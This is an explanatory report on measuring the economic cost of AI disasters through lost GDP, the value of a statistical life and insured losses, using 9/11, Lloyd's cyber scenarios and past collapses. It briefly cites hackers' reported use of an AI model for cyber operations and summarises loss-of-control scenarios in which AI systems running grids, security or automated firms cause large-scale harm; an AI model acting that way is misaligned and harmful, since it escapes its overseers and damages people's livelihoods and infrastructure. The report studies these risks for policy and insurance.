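# Economic loss metrics for AI disasters: lost output, the value of a statistical life and insurers' loss curves

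## What is counted when a disaster is given a money value

An AI disaster is an event in which the failure, misuse or loss of control of an AI system causes large-scale harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), describes a range from linked failures at many businesses, through AI-assisted bioterrorism, to, in the view of some experts, human extinction. Deciding how much to spend on preventing such events, or what to charge for insuring against them, eventually requires estimating the harm in money. The three methods for doing this were all developed for older hazards such as storms, road accidents and wars.

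Economists and governments mostly look at lost output. They start from a forecast of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. They then estimate how far the disaster would push GDP below that forecast and add up the shortfall over a fixed period. The usual name for the total is GDP at risk. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, uses a five-year period in the scenarios it publishes with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. A finance ministry can use GDP at risk to rank national threats or to judge how large a rescue package might need to be.

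Safety regulators begin with deaths. A transport department considering a new braking standard multiplies the number of deaths the standard would prevent by an official value of a statistical life (VSL) and compares the result with the cost of the brakes. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. Economists infer it from surveys and from evidence such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs.

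Insurers care about what their contracts oblige them to pay. They draw a loss curve, which shows the chance of a loss above any given size in a year. They use the whole curve to set prices, and they hold capital to cover the rare, very large losses at its far end.

These methods can rank the same two events in opposite orders. A disease that killed mainly retired people, without scaring others into staying home, would barely reduce GDP, but the deaths would count as an enormous loss at any official VSL. A week without cloud computing might kill almost nobody but cost billions in lost output, and insurers would pay only a fraction of that.

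### Choices that come before the arithmetic

Economists separate stocks from flows. A stock is wealth that exists at one moment, such as buildings, machines or software. A flow is income or output over a period. Most disasters reduce both, and adding the two losses together can easily count the same loss twice.

Suppose a fire destroys a factory that earned its owner $10 million a year after wages, materials and upkeep, and would have kept doing so indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer would have paid $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million for it, because $200 million in the bank yields the same $10 million a year. That price already includes all the factory's future income, discounted to today, so adding another $200 million for lost future income would count the same loss twice. But if a replacement costs $200 million and takes two years to build, the owner also loses two years' income,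 worth about $19 million today, which brings the full loss to about $219 million. Lost wages also count, for as long as the workers can't find other work.

Losses from deaths can also be counted twice. What people would pay to stay alive already reflects what they expect to earn and enjoy, so an analyst who values a death at a VSL and then adds the dead person's future wages counts much of those wages twice. *9/11 Terrorism* (Nanto 2004), a report for the US Congress, notes in a footnote that lost working time lowers GDP while rebuilding raises it. Adding a fall in GDP growth to a list of losses may therefore repeat costs already included. GDP can also grow at a healthy rate in a city that burns down and rebuilds, while its people are poorer than before.

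Losses are also divided into direct and indirect, but studies define these terms differently. *Review of Studies of the Economic Impact of the September 11, 2001* (2002), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts deaths, injuries, property damage, emergency response and clean-up as direct losses. Its indirect losses are the pay and profits lost when firms close, the losses of other firms that depended on them, and the resulting cuts in spending. *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) classes the closure of firms at the site as direct business interruption and uses "indirect" only for the effects on the rest of the economy. Adding GAO's direct losses to Rose and Blomberg's indirect losses can therefore omit the closed firms' losses, while the opposite combination can count them twice.

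Some payments after a disaster transfer a loss without reducing it. When an insurer pays for a burnt warehouse, the insurer bears the loss instead of the owner, but society still has one warehouse fewer. In *Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack on New York City*, Bram, Orr and Rapaport (2002) point out that insurance, charity and federal compensation help the families who receive them but do not change the overall cost. Tax revenue lost because incomes have fallen is not a separate loss either, since the fall in gross incomes already includes it.

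Whether a payment is only a transfer, however, depends on whose losses count. In the most complete early study of the 2001 attacks, a New York business group put the total at $83 billion. It then subtracted $37 billion of private insurance money, $14 billion of federal payments and $16 billion of extra economic activity, which left a net loss of $16 billion. That subtraction makes sense for the city, because most of the insurance and federal money came from outside, but not for the country, because American taxpayers and policyholders supplied much of it. By contrast, a bank that moved its staff from Manhattan to New Jersey was a loss to New York but hardly one to the United States. The total can change greatly with the area covered. GAO cites one study in which the New York metropolitan area lost $2.7 billion of income in 2001 and all US metropolitan areas together lost about $191 billion.

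Analysts then have to choose how many years to cover and which consequences to include. Bram and colleagues ended their count in June 2002. A tally for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks in City Journal, the magazine of a conservative think tank, adds roughly $1 trillion for homeland security and more than that for the war in Afghanistan. It also cites a Brown University estimate of $8 trillion for all the spending that followed. Rose and Blomberg argue that the later security measures are a cost of the attacks, but they take no position on the Iraq war. A government partly chooses its response, so a total that includes the wars depends on the country's politics as well as on the disaster.

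The last choice is the baseline, the forecast of what would have happened without the disaster. New York City lost 147,000 private-sector jobs between December 2000 and March 2002, but 55,000 of them had gone by September 2001 because the economy was already shrinking. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute those earlier losses to the September 11 attacks. Bram and colleagues instead used a forecasting model to estimate what employment would have been without the attacks, and put the shortfall at 49,000 to 71,000 jobs in February 2002, when it was near its worst. One team in Rose and Blomberg's comparison could not separate the effects of the attacks from those of the recession. It estimated a national loss of between zero, if the recession explains the whole decline, and $549 billion, if the attacks do.

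### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Trout and colleagues take these attacks as a precedent for an AI catastrophe. In 2026 dollars, they value the lives lost at $14 billion and the property lost at $42 billion, and they put the total at about $150 billion once lost output is included. These figures draw on two decades of estimates that counted economic, insured and welfare losses separately.

Economic loss means all the property, output and clean-up costs that an event causes, whoever bears them. Lloyd's uses the term more narrowly, for lost GDP alone. GAO found eight studies of losses from the September 11 attacks, by seven organisations, and judged most of their totals not comparable. The New York State budget office estimated $54 billion, while the city comptroller estimated $90 billion to $105 billion, partly because his office attributed the whole slowdown after September to the attacks.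 The New York City Partnership (2001) estimated $83 billion and found that Lower Manhattan had lost 100,000 jobs and almost 30% of its office space.

A year after the Partnership's first version, Bram and colleagues estimated the loss at only $33 billion to $36 billion. They counted $7.8 billion of lost lifetime earnings, $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion of lost wages, and $21.6 billion to clean up the site and replace or repair buildings and infrastructure. Their estimate was lower partly because it covered a shorter period and left out lost profits. But the early guesses were also too high, because fewer people had died than officials first feared and the clean-up was quicker and cheaper than expected.

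None of this measures the loss to the national economy. In the 2009 studies that Rose and Blomberg review, most estimates of lost US GDP fall between $35 billion and $109 billion, in 2006 dollars. *The Economic Impacts of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, by Rose, Oladosu, Lee and Asay, gives the most detailed breakdown. Firms around the World Trade Center could have lost $43 billion of output, but 95% of the more than 1,100 businesses there quickly found new premises, and the actual loss was $12 billion. Knock-on effects added $14 billion. The great majority of the loss came from fear, which led people to fly and travel less for almost two years. This cost $50 billion directly and $60 billion through the rest of the economy.

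That last result deserves some caution because the four components add up to $136 billion, while Rose and Blomberg's table gives $109 billion for the same model, and they do not explain the difference. Nanto also observed that people who cut back on travel spend most of the savings on other things. The model is built to allow for such shifts, but its estimate depends on how well it does so.

Insured loss is the part of the economic loss that insurers must pay under their contracts. *9/11 and Insurance, One Year Later* (Insurance Journal, 2002) reported an estimate of $40.2 billion for the 9/11 attacks. *Terrorism Risk* (Hartwig and Wilkinson, 2011) later put the figure at $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, about two-fifths of the Partnership's total. Most of this was for things other than property damage. The largest item was business interruption, at $11 billion. Buildings and other property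 came to $9.6 billion, liability claims to $7.5 billion, workers' compensation to $1.8 billion and life insurance to $1 billion.

An "insured loss" figure may exclude some types of insurance, so its coverage needs checking. A widely used industry estimate of $20.3 billion, reported by Insurance Journal (2002), covers property and business interruption but omits liability, workers' compensation, aviation and life. Much of the harm also never reached an insurer. Business interruption cover normally requires physical damage, so an undamaged hotel in Florida that lost its guests usually had no claim.

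Welfare loss is the fall in people's wellbeing, stated in money or as an equivalent fall in consumption. Blomberg and Hess, whose work Rose and Blomberg summarise, estimated that the attacks cost the United States about $60 billion of GDP and caused a welfare loss of about $80 billion. Converting lost wellbeing into money requires a value for relative risk aversion, which describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person grows richer. Blomberg and Hess used 2, a standard choice.

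The 2009 studies' $80 billion estimate for the September 11 attacks is a macroeconomic figure. CREATE, the University of Southern California centre that coordinated the studies, noted that the project excluded the value of the 3,000 lives lost and the cost of treating post-traumatic stress. GDP is a poor guide to such harm because hospital bills for the injured count as output. City Journal estimates the human losses, in 2025 dollars, at a little over $16 billion for the deaths and about $30 billion for lasting damage to health. The health figure uses compensation and treatment costs as a proxy, so it measures what the government paid and leaves out uncompensated pain.

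Each figure in Trout and colleagues can be traced to an older number in the works they cite or in those works' own sources. The figures are about 1.8 times the older numbers, which is roughly the factor by which US consumer prices rose between 2001 and 2026.

| In 2026 dollars | Older figure it matches | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 billion, lives | $7.8 billion, Bram and colleagues | Expected pay until retirement of about 2,780 New York workers | Other victims, injuries, and any value of life beyond pay |
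| $42 billion, property | $22.7 billion, Grossi, as cited by Rose and Blomberg | Buildings, contents, infrastructure and clean-up | Lost income |
| $150 billion, total | $83 billion, New York City Partnership, as cited by GAO | Lives, property, clean-up and lost income in New York City | Losses elsewhere in the country |

The figure for lives is an estimate of lost earnings, not a VSL. Trout and colleagues cite Nanto, who took it from Bram and colleagues. Bram and colleagues assumed that the dead had earned $127,000 a year on average and had 22 years left to work. They let pay grow at the rate of inflation and set the discount rate equal to it, so the two cancel. Lost earnings are then $127,000 × 22, or about $2.8 million per worker, and $7.8 billion for 2,780 workers. The amount per worker is about $5 million in today's money, close to the US Department of Transportation's VSL at the time,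 which was worth about $5.5 million in 2025 dollars, according to City Journal.

They agree by coincidence, because about half the dead worked in finance, where incomes averaged close to $200,000. For Manhattan workers outside finance and insurance, who averaged $57,000, the same formula gives about $1.25 million, and for a retired person it gives zero. GAO raised this objection to the Partnership, which had also valued lives by lost earnings. The Partnership replied that it had not meant to imply that high earners' lives are worth more.

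The property figure is sound, but it covers more than its label suggests. Grossi's *Property Damage and Insured Losses from the 2001 World Trade Center Attacks* (2009) includes infrastructure and the cost of clearing the site.

Subtracting $14 billion and $42 billion from the $150 billion total leaves $94 billion, and Trout and colleagues attribute the bulk of the losses to a "fear factor". But the evidence about fear comes from the national model of air travel, while the Partnership for New York City's *Working Together to Accelerate New York's Recovery* (2001) describes the $83 billion behind their total as damage to the city's economy. The remainder from a study of the city cannot measure an effect that another study found nationally. A consistent national sum would add the lost GDP of $35 billion to $109 billion to the $36.5 billion that CREATE reports for destroyed property and lost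 lifetime earnings, all in 2006 dollars. That is roughly $115 billion to $240 billion at 2026 prices. So $150 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude, and the claim that fear did more economic damage than destruction has decent support, though not from the subtraction.

### What AI makes harder

Economists disagreed by hundreds of billions of dollars about the losses from the 2001 attacks, even though the attacks had a date, a place and known perpetrators. An AI disaster may have none of these. Trout and colleagues mention an espionage campaign, disclosed in 2025, in which Chinese state-backed hackers reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model for 80% to 90% of their tactical operations. People chose the targets and would probably have attacked some of them without AI. If such a group would have caused $1 billion of damage without AI and causes $4 billion with it (illustrative figures),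 the loss due to AI is $3 billion. An insurer that covers hacking owes its share of the whole $4 billion, whatever tools the hackers used. A court might arrive at a different figure, depending on whom it holds responsible.

The harm may also be spread across many firms, with a small loss at each. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect a great many firms at once. Suppose a faulty model costs 100,000 businesses $20,000 each, and all of them have policies that pay only for losses above $25,000 (again illustrative). The economic loss is $2 billion and the insured loss is zero. Many of the businesses might never notice. Most claims that did arise would fall under cyber or liability policies that were not written with AI in mind, and they might not be recorded as AI losses. Recovery could also be harder.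 Firms in Lower Manhattan limited their losses by moving into other people's offices, but firms with a faulty model would have fewer substitutes if the alternatives shared the same fault.

The baseline is the hardest problem, because AI is changing the forecast against which economists would measure the loss. Trout and colleagues describe AI investment as a primary driver of recent US growth, and they expect that firms might freeze or reverse their use of AI after a catastrophe, much as insurers' retreat from terrorism risk held up construction and aviation after 2001. Suppose a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States, would grow by 3% a year with AI and 2% without it (the growth rates are illustrative). A disaster that ended AI's contribution for five years would cost about $4.8 trillion measured against the 3% forecast, but nothing beyond the direct damage measured against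 the 2% forecast.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A government that has already accepted AI and wants to know what preventing the accident is worth should use the forecast that includes AI. If it is still deciding whether to allow the technology, it must start from the world without AI, and the lost $4.8 trillion is then a benefit that was never realized.

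## Measuring the output an AI disaster would destroy

An analyst works out GDP at risk in five steps: forecast output without the disaster, estimate the initial shock, choose a path for the recovery, add up the yearly gaps, and discount the later ones to today's value. As a formula:

GDP at risk = the sum, over years t = 1 to 5, of (Bₜ − Dₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ is forecast output in year t, Dₜ is output after the disaster, and r is the yearly discount rate.

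Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much that the choice of baseline alone can change the estimated loss tenfold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for world output, including one in which growth continues at the historical 2.07% a year and another in which it jumps to 18%. Suppose a disaster held a $100 trillion world economy at the same size for five years. The undiscounted loss would be about $32 trillion against the slower scenario and $344 trillion against the faster one.

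Analysts usually estimate the size of the shock from earlier events. For a pandemic scenario, Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies drew on past pandemics, data from COVID-19 and advice from academics, and considered how different regions would cope.

Lost output depends even more on the recovery path than on the initial shock. The table is based on a $100 trillion economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year, with a discount rate of 5%. All figures are illustrative.

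| What happens to output | Loss over five years | Loss over all future years |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary dip: 10% below forecast in year 1, 5% in year 2, then back to forecast | $15 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Permanently lower level: 10% below forecast for good | $47 trillion | $515 trillion |
| Permanently slower growth: 2% a year instead of 3% | $13 trillion | $1,750 trillion |

Slower growth looks like the mildest of these outcomes over five years, but it is by far the worst in the long run. This makes a five-year limit a serious weakness when measuring AI disasters, because a retreat from the technology after a catastrophe could lower growth for decades. Over longer periods, however, the totals depend heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4% instead of 5%, a permanently lower level of output costs $1,030 trillion and slower growth costs $5,200 trillion. A five-year limit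 avoids most of that sensitivity because it leaves out all losses after the fifth year.

### The payment-system scenario

In the best-known use of the method on a digital disaster, Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge centre modelled a cyberattack on a major financial payments system at three levels of severity. The "major" version costs the world $2.2 trillion of output over five years and has a probability of 3.32%. The "severe" version has a probability of 0.50%, but the announcement gives no loss for it. The "extreme" version costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. The average loss across the three, weighted by probability, is $3.5 trillion, of which the United States bears $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. After allowing for the likelihood that no attack happens, Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $140 billion.

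These figures are consistent. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is $138 billion, which rounds to the published figure. The missing loss, for the severe version, can be calculated from the others. The major version contributes $73 billion to the expected loss (3.32% × $2.2 trillion), and the extreme version contributes $19 billion (0.12% × $16 trillion). That leaves about $46 billion for the severe version, which at a probability of 0.50% implies a loss of about $9 trillion.

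The time period is less clear. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but labels the same numbers "1 in 30-year", "1 in 200-year" and "1 in 1,000 year". A 1-in-30-year event normally has a chance of about 3.3% each year. The glossary for the series has the same conflict, because it defines probability over five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss.

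If the probabilities cover five years, the expected loss is about $28 billion a year, and the three attacks are roughly 1-in-150, 1-in-1,000 and 1-in-4,200-year events. If they are yearly, the expected loss is $138 billion a year, or about $690 billion over five years, and the chance of at least one such attack in that time is 18% instead of 4%. The written definitions fit the five-year reading better, but 1/30 and 1/200 match the first two probabilities too closely for the labels to be a writing error. The expected loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of five.

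Lloyd's and Cambridge applied the same method to other hazards, including a pandemic and, in *Counting the economic cost*, a long economic stagnation. Dividing each expected loss by the average loss gives the total probability the modellers must have used.

| Scenario | Five-year loss, mildest to worst | Share of five-year world GDP | Weighted average | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
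| Payment-system cyberattack | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | about 0.3% to 2.4% | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | 3.9% |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion | 1.1% to 6.4% | $13.6 trillion | $396 billion | 2.9% |
| Stagnation | $4.6 trillion to $17 trillion | 0.7% to 2.6% | $5.2 trillion | $62 billion | 1.2% |

The cyberattack's share of GDP uses the baseline of roughly $650 trillion that the other two scenarios imply. The worst pandemic costs $41.7 trillion over five years, about a third of one year's world output. An AI-assisted pandemic could cost more, because it could be far more lethal than any in the historical data behind that estimate.

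### Estimates for AI itself

No scenario in the series seems to involve a disaster caused by AI. A later addition covers a solar storm, according to Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss*. Trout and colleagues therefore argue by analogy that if AI catastrophes are anything like cyber ones, they could quickly put trillions of dollars of five-year GDP at risk in North America and Europe. The payment-system attack fits this estimate, with an average loss of about $2.1 trillion for those two regions.

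Official exercises may eventually produce better estimates. In October, Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that G7 finance ministers had approved drills resembling the cyber catastrophes that insurers already model. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance.

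*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, has the fullest set of estimates for AI disasters so far. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system and found 40, but only 12 had an outcome concrete enough to value in money. Some of the 12 valuations are based on deaths or medical costs. Others are based on lost output or on damage from earlier disasters, and three of these show how much a valuation depends on what the scenario is compared with.

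In the first scenario, a web of automated companies becomes so harmful that humanity has to shut it down, which brings "decades of economic dislocation". Stix and colleagues applied the 15% fall in world GDP between 1929 and 1932 to the 2025 figure of $111.3 trillion, which gives a one-year loss of $16.7 trillion. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, and growth and discounting cancelled out, the total would be $334 trillion. This is twenty times the estimate by Stix and colleagues, which supports their description of it as extremely conservative.

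The second is a blackout caused by AI systems that run the electricity grid. They assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months, and valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. This gives a loss of $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. It is the most transparent of the estimates, because a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

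Stix and colleagues estimated the loss from an AI security system that paralyses American hospitals, ports and banks by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes to the size of the US economy. Hurricane Maria caused damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's GDP in 2017, and 87% of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. Scaling up Hurricane Sandy in the same way gives $1.28 trillion. They averaged the two to get $13.3 trillion, but this average is not very informative because the two figures differ by a factor of twenty. Hurricanes also mostly destroy buildings and equipment, which are a stock, whereas the AI system in this scenario mainly interrupts a flow of services.

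These estimates fall in much the same range as the Lloyd's scenarios, but that agreement is weak evidence because both groups took their shocks from historical disasters. Economists have at least measured how often such collapses have happened and how deep they went.

### The record of past collapses

In 2006 the economist Robert Barro searched the records of 35 countries for falls in GDP per person of at least 15%, measured from peak to lowest point. He found 60, averaging 29%, which implied a probability of 1.7% a year for a typical country. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, improved the data and lowered the threshold to 10%. They found 152 collapses of GDP in 36 countries, averaging 21%, and 95 collapses of consumer spending in 24 countries, averaging 22%. The probability on either measure was about 3.5% a year, or roughly one chance in six over five years.

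The largest collapses were much worse. German GDP per person fell 74% by 1946, while consumption fell 64% in Greece and Japan during the Second World War and 68% in Taiwan. American GDP fell 29% in the Great Depression. The two world wars and the Depression did the most damage, and rich countries have had few disasters of this size since 1948, so one in six is probably too high for a rich country in peacetime. On the other hand, statistics tend to disappear during the worst crises. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore because those countries' data stop during the Second World War, when both almost certainly suffered a collapse.

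A fall from peak to trough is also smaller than the gap against a forecast, because the economy would otherwise have kept growing. The average collapse lasted three and a half years. With the sample's usual growth of 2% a year, an economy that ends that period 21% below its old peak is about 26% below where it would have been.

The United States appears to have caught up with its earlier growth trend. Barro and Ursúa note that the trend line of American GDP before 1914 also fits the figures after 1950, but they found the United States almost unique in this. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated the typical path of consumption in a disaster from more than 100 years of data on 24 countries. Consumption reached its lowest point after six years, about 30% below its peak, and later regained roughly half of the loss.

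A five-year count would therefore stop before the average disaster reached its worst point, and would miss a permanent loss of around 15%. For AI disasters on the scale of a world war, a permanent loss is a better starting assumption than a temporary dip.

### From lost consumption to lost welfare

Barro and Ursúa collected data on consumption because GDP can be a misleading measure of welfare loss. British GDP rose during both world wars as the government bought weapons, while consumer spending fell by 17% each time. In the United States after 1945, demobilisation cut GDP by 16% without reducing consumption. Estimates of welfare loss start with consumption because people live on what they consume.

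A dollar matters more to someone who has little. Economists usually represent this with the function

u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)

where c is consumption, u is the welfare it brings, and η (eta), the relative risk aversion, sets the strength of this effect. (At η = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use the logarithm of c instead.) Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that studies in finance and macroeconomics put η between 2 and 5. One way to estimate it is from the stock market. Shares have historically returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills, and Barro and Ursúa found that the risk of disasters explains this if investors have an η of 3.5.

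With η = 2, the function becomes u(c) = −1/c. If normal consumption is 1, normal welfare is −1. A 10% loss lowers welfare to −1/0.9 = −1.11, a fall of 0.11. A 50% loss lowers it to −2, a fall of 1, and a 90% loss lowers it to −10, a fall of 9. One unit of welfare is the value a full year's normal consumption would have if every dollar counted only as much as the last dollar does in normal times.

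| Fall in consumption | Welfare loss at η = 2 | At η = 3.5 | At η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 126 | 2,500 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the loss in dollars grows nine times while the loss in welfare grows 81 times, even with the lowest η. The choice of η scarcely matters for a 10% loss, yet it changes the result for a 90% loss by a factor of almost 300. Economists calibrated η on ordinary investment risks and survivable disasters, so they have little basis for choosing between 9 and 2,500. (As consumption approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.)

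Averages can mislead because the welfare loss also depends on how the lost consumption is spread. Suppose total consumption falls by 10% (again illustrative). By the same arithmetic, with η = 2, the average welfare loss is 0.11 if everyone loses 10%, 0.2 if only a fifth of the population is affected and loses half its consumption, and 1 if only a ninth is affected and loses 90%. Barro and Ursúa acknowledge that per-person figures ignore such differences within a country. An AI failure that ruined one region or occupation could therefore do far more harm than its effect on national output would suggest.

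### What GDP leaves out

GDP doesn't count deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020, *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*). Martin and Pindyck use the pandemic as their main example of a catastrophe that kills huge numbers of people but has minimal effect on GDP or the survivors' consumption.

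That goes too far for most countries. Barro and colleagues compared growth in 42 countries with their deaths from influenza and from combat, which let them separate the pandemic from the First World War. Each 1% of the population that died of influenza went with a fall of about 3% in GDP per person. In the typical country, GDP fell by 6% and consumption by 8%. The claim fits the United States better, where a summary by the NBER, *Social and Economic Impacts of the 1918 Influenza Epidemic*, gives a fall in GDP of only 1.5%. But this may not be an independent measurement, because 1.5% is also what the international relationship predicts from the American death rate of 0.5%. (Martin and Pindyck put deaths at 4% to 5% of the population in the United States and Europe, which is far above the 550,000 American deaths that Barro and colleagues count.)

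Even a correct GDP figure measures only the disruption and omits the value of the lives lost. *Pandemic risk* reviewed earlier research and found that almost all studies of influenza's economic cost had counted lost income and ignored the value of the lives. It cites a World Bank estimate that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 might reduce world GDP by about 5%, with some 60% of the fall coming from people's efforts to avoid infection. Most of the lost output would then come from changes in the behaviour of people who were never physically harmed, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

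A sensible measure of disaster should not improve because people have died, but GDP per person can. Suppose labour accounts for two-thirds of output and a disease kills 2% of workers but leaves every building and machine intact. Total output falls by about 1.3%, so output per survivor rises by about 0.7%. Something like this may have happened after the 1918 influenza pandemic. *The sooner, the better*, a study of measures against COVID-19, describes research by Brainerd and Siegler, who found that income per person grew faster over the next decade in the American states with the worst influenza. They attributed this to the larger amount of capital per worker. Correia and colleagues found the reverse for cities, so the long-run effect remains in dispute.

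GDP also leaves out unpaid goods. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists free digital services among the things that AI will make harder to measure. If a fault took a free AI tutor away from millions of children, GDP would hardly change. If their parents then hired human tutors, GDP might rise, as it can when a city rebuilds after a fire.

The most troubling case for AI is an economy that no longer depends on people. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that machines produce in place of workers, so that the same GDP provides income to fewer wage earners. Measured output is then no longer a good guide to how much people can spend. The paper is about financial crises and deliberately excludes loss of control, but its mechanism applies to both. Suppose, for illustration, that output is forecast to be $30 trillion a year,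 of which people would consume $20 trillion. Automated firms instead raise output to $45 trillion and put most of it into more machines, while people's consumption falls to $10 trillion. GDP at risk is then minus $15 trillion a year, which would count as a large gain, even though at η = 2 each person has lost one unit of welfare.

Stix and colleagues still defend economic impact as a measure because it is "standardized and readily available", and they cite studies of power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes in which worse and longer events cost more. They accept that it may not be the perfect proxy, but argue that measures of health or wellbeing would need a lot of work before anyone could apply them to AI scenarios. The historical record supports their point about availability. Barro and Ursúa traced GDP back to before the First World War in 36 countries, and nobody has a comparable series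 for wellbeing. Finance ministries also have good reason to care about output itself, because taxes and debt payments depend on it.

GDP works as a measure of harm for a disaster that destroys a few percent of output, kills few people and spreads its losses widely. A 10% fall in consumption lowers welfare by 0.11 units at η = 2, so counting dollars understates the harm by only about a tenth. The payment-system attack probably belongs in this group. But all the evidence that Stix and colleagues cite comes from economies in which people do the work and buy most of what it produces, so hurting people reduces output. Advanced AI could break that connection, and GDP would then be least reliable in the scenarios where people had lost the most.

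## Converting deaths into money

GDP leaves out the value of lives, so government economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to weigh deaths against dollars. They estimate it from what people routinely pay to reduce small risks of death.

### A statistical life

Suppose each of 100,000 people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year because of a faulty product, and each would pay $142 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call that one expected death a statistical life, and its value is $14.2 million. Nobody knows who will die if the risk remains. There is a 37% chance that nobody will, and a 26% chance that two or more people will.

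Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, write that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is "emphatically not the value of a human life". The VSL also does not apply to risks large enough to dominate a person's decisions.

The formal derivation starts with one person's expected welfare:

Expected welfare = (1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w)

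Here p is the probability of dying this year, w is the person's wealth, u(w) is the welfare that wealth brings if the person lives, and v(w) is the welfare of leaving it to heirs. Now raise p by a tiny amount, dp, and ask how much extra wealth, dw, would leave the person exactly as well off as before. The answer is

VSL = dw ÷ dp = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

where u′(w) and v′(w) are the welfare from one more dollar in life and as a bequest. Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution. The top line is how much better it is to live than to die, and the bottom line is the expected worth of an extra dollar. If p is very small and the person has no interest in bequests, the formula shrinks to u(w) ÷ u′(w). A VSL of $14.2 million then means that staying alive is worth 14.2 million times as much to this person as one more dollar.

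Rich people have a higher VSL than poor people even if both enjoy life equally, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. The dispute over how to value deaths in poor countries is about whether this difference should count.

### Wages and surveys

Most American estimates come from pay in dangerous jobs. Economists collect data on thousands of workers and fit an equation such as

W = a + b × R + c × X + e

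W is a worker's yearly pay, R is the yearly chance of a fatal accident in that job, and X is other things that affect pay, such as schooling and experience. The constant a is basic pay, c is the effect of X, and e is the pay the equation leaves unexplained. The VSL is b, the extra pay per unit of risk. Suppose a roofer has a risk of 14 in 100,000 and earns $1,420 a year more than a similar worker with a risk of 4 in 100,000 (illustrative figures). The difference in risk is 1 in 10,000, so b is $1,420 × 10,000, or $14.2 million.

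Estimating the value of a statistical life from wages works only if workers know the risks and can choose between jobs. People who mind danger less tend to take the dangerous jobs, and accept less extra pay than others would want. Risky work is often dirty or tiring too, and an equation that omits these conditions will attribute the extra pay for them to danger. Purchases of safer cars or bicycle helmets provide similar evidence, with similar problems.

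Surveys can reach people who don't work and cover risks that no job involves. Their main weakness is that answers often barely change with the size of the risk. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and also $100 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $5 million.

Hubbell and Krupnick point to an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries, and argue that after five decades of scrutiny the uncertainty is acceptable for public policy. That is reasonable for random error, but a large number of studies does less to correct a bias that the studies share.

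Some of the apparent disagreement is due to inflation. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) cites a median American estimate of about $7 million, from a 2003 review by Viscusi and Aldy. This looks like half the current official values because it is in 2000 dollars; at 2025 prices it is about $13 million.

### Official values

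The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013, multiplying the old figure by the rise in prices and by the rise in real incomes. Prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, which accounts for most of the 56% increase.

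Over a longer period, changes in the evidence have mattered more. After inflation, the department's VSL is more than two and a half times what it was in 2001, while American earnings have grown far less. An analyst who takes a VSL from an old study and adjusts it only for prices can therefore end up with a figure well below current practice.

Britain's Department for Transport values a prevented death at a little over £2 million (less than $3 million). Income explains only part of the gap. British output per person is about 60% of the American level, so scaling the American value of $14.2 million by income would give about $8.5 million. Differences in method probably explain much of the rest, because the British value is based on a survey from the 1990s and the American one on wage studies. American officials could therefore report a welfare loss several times larger than British officials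 would for the same transatlantic AI accident.

### Age, income and injury

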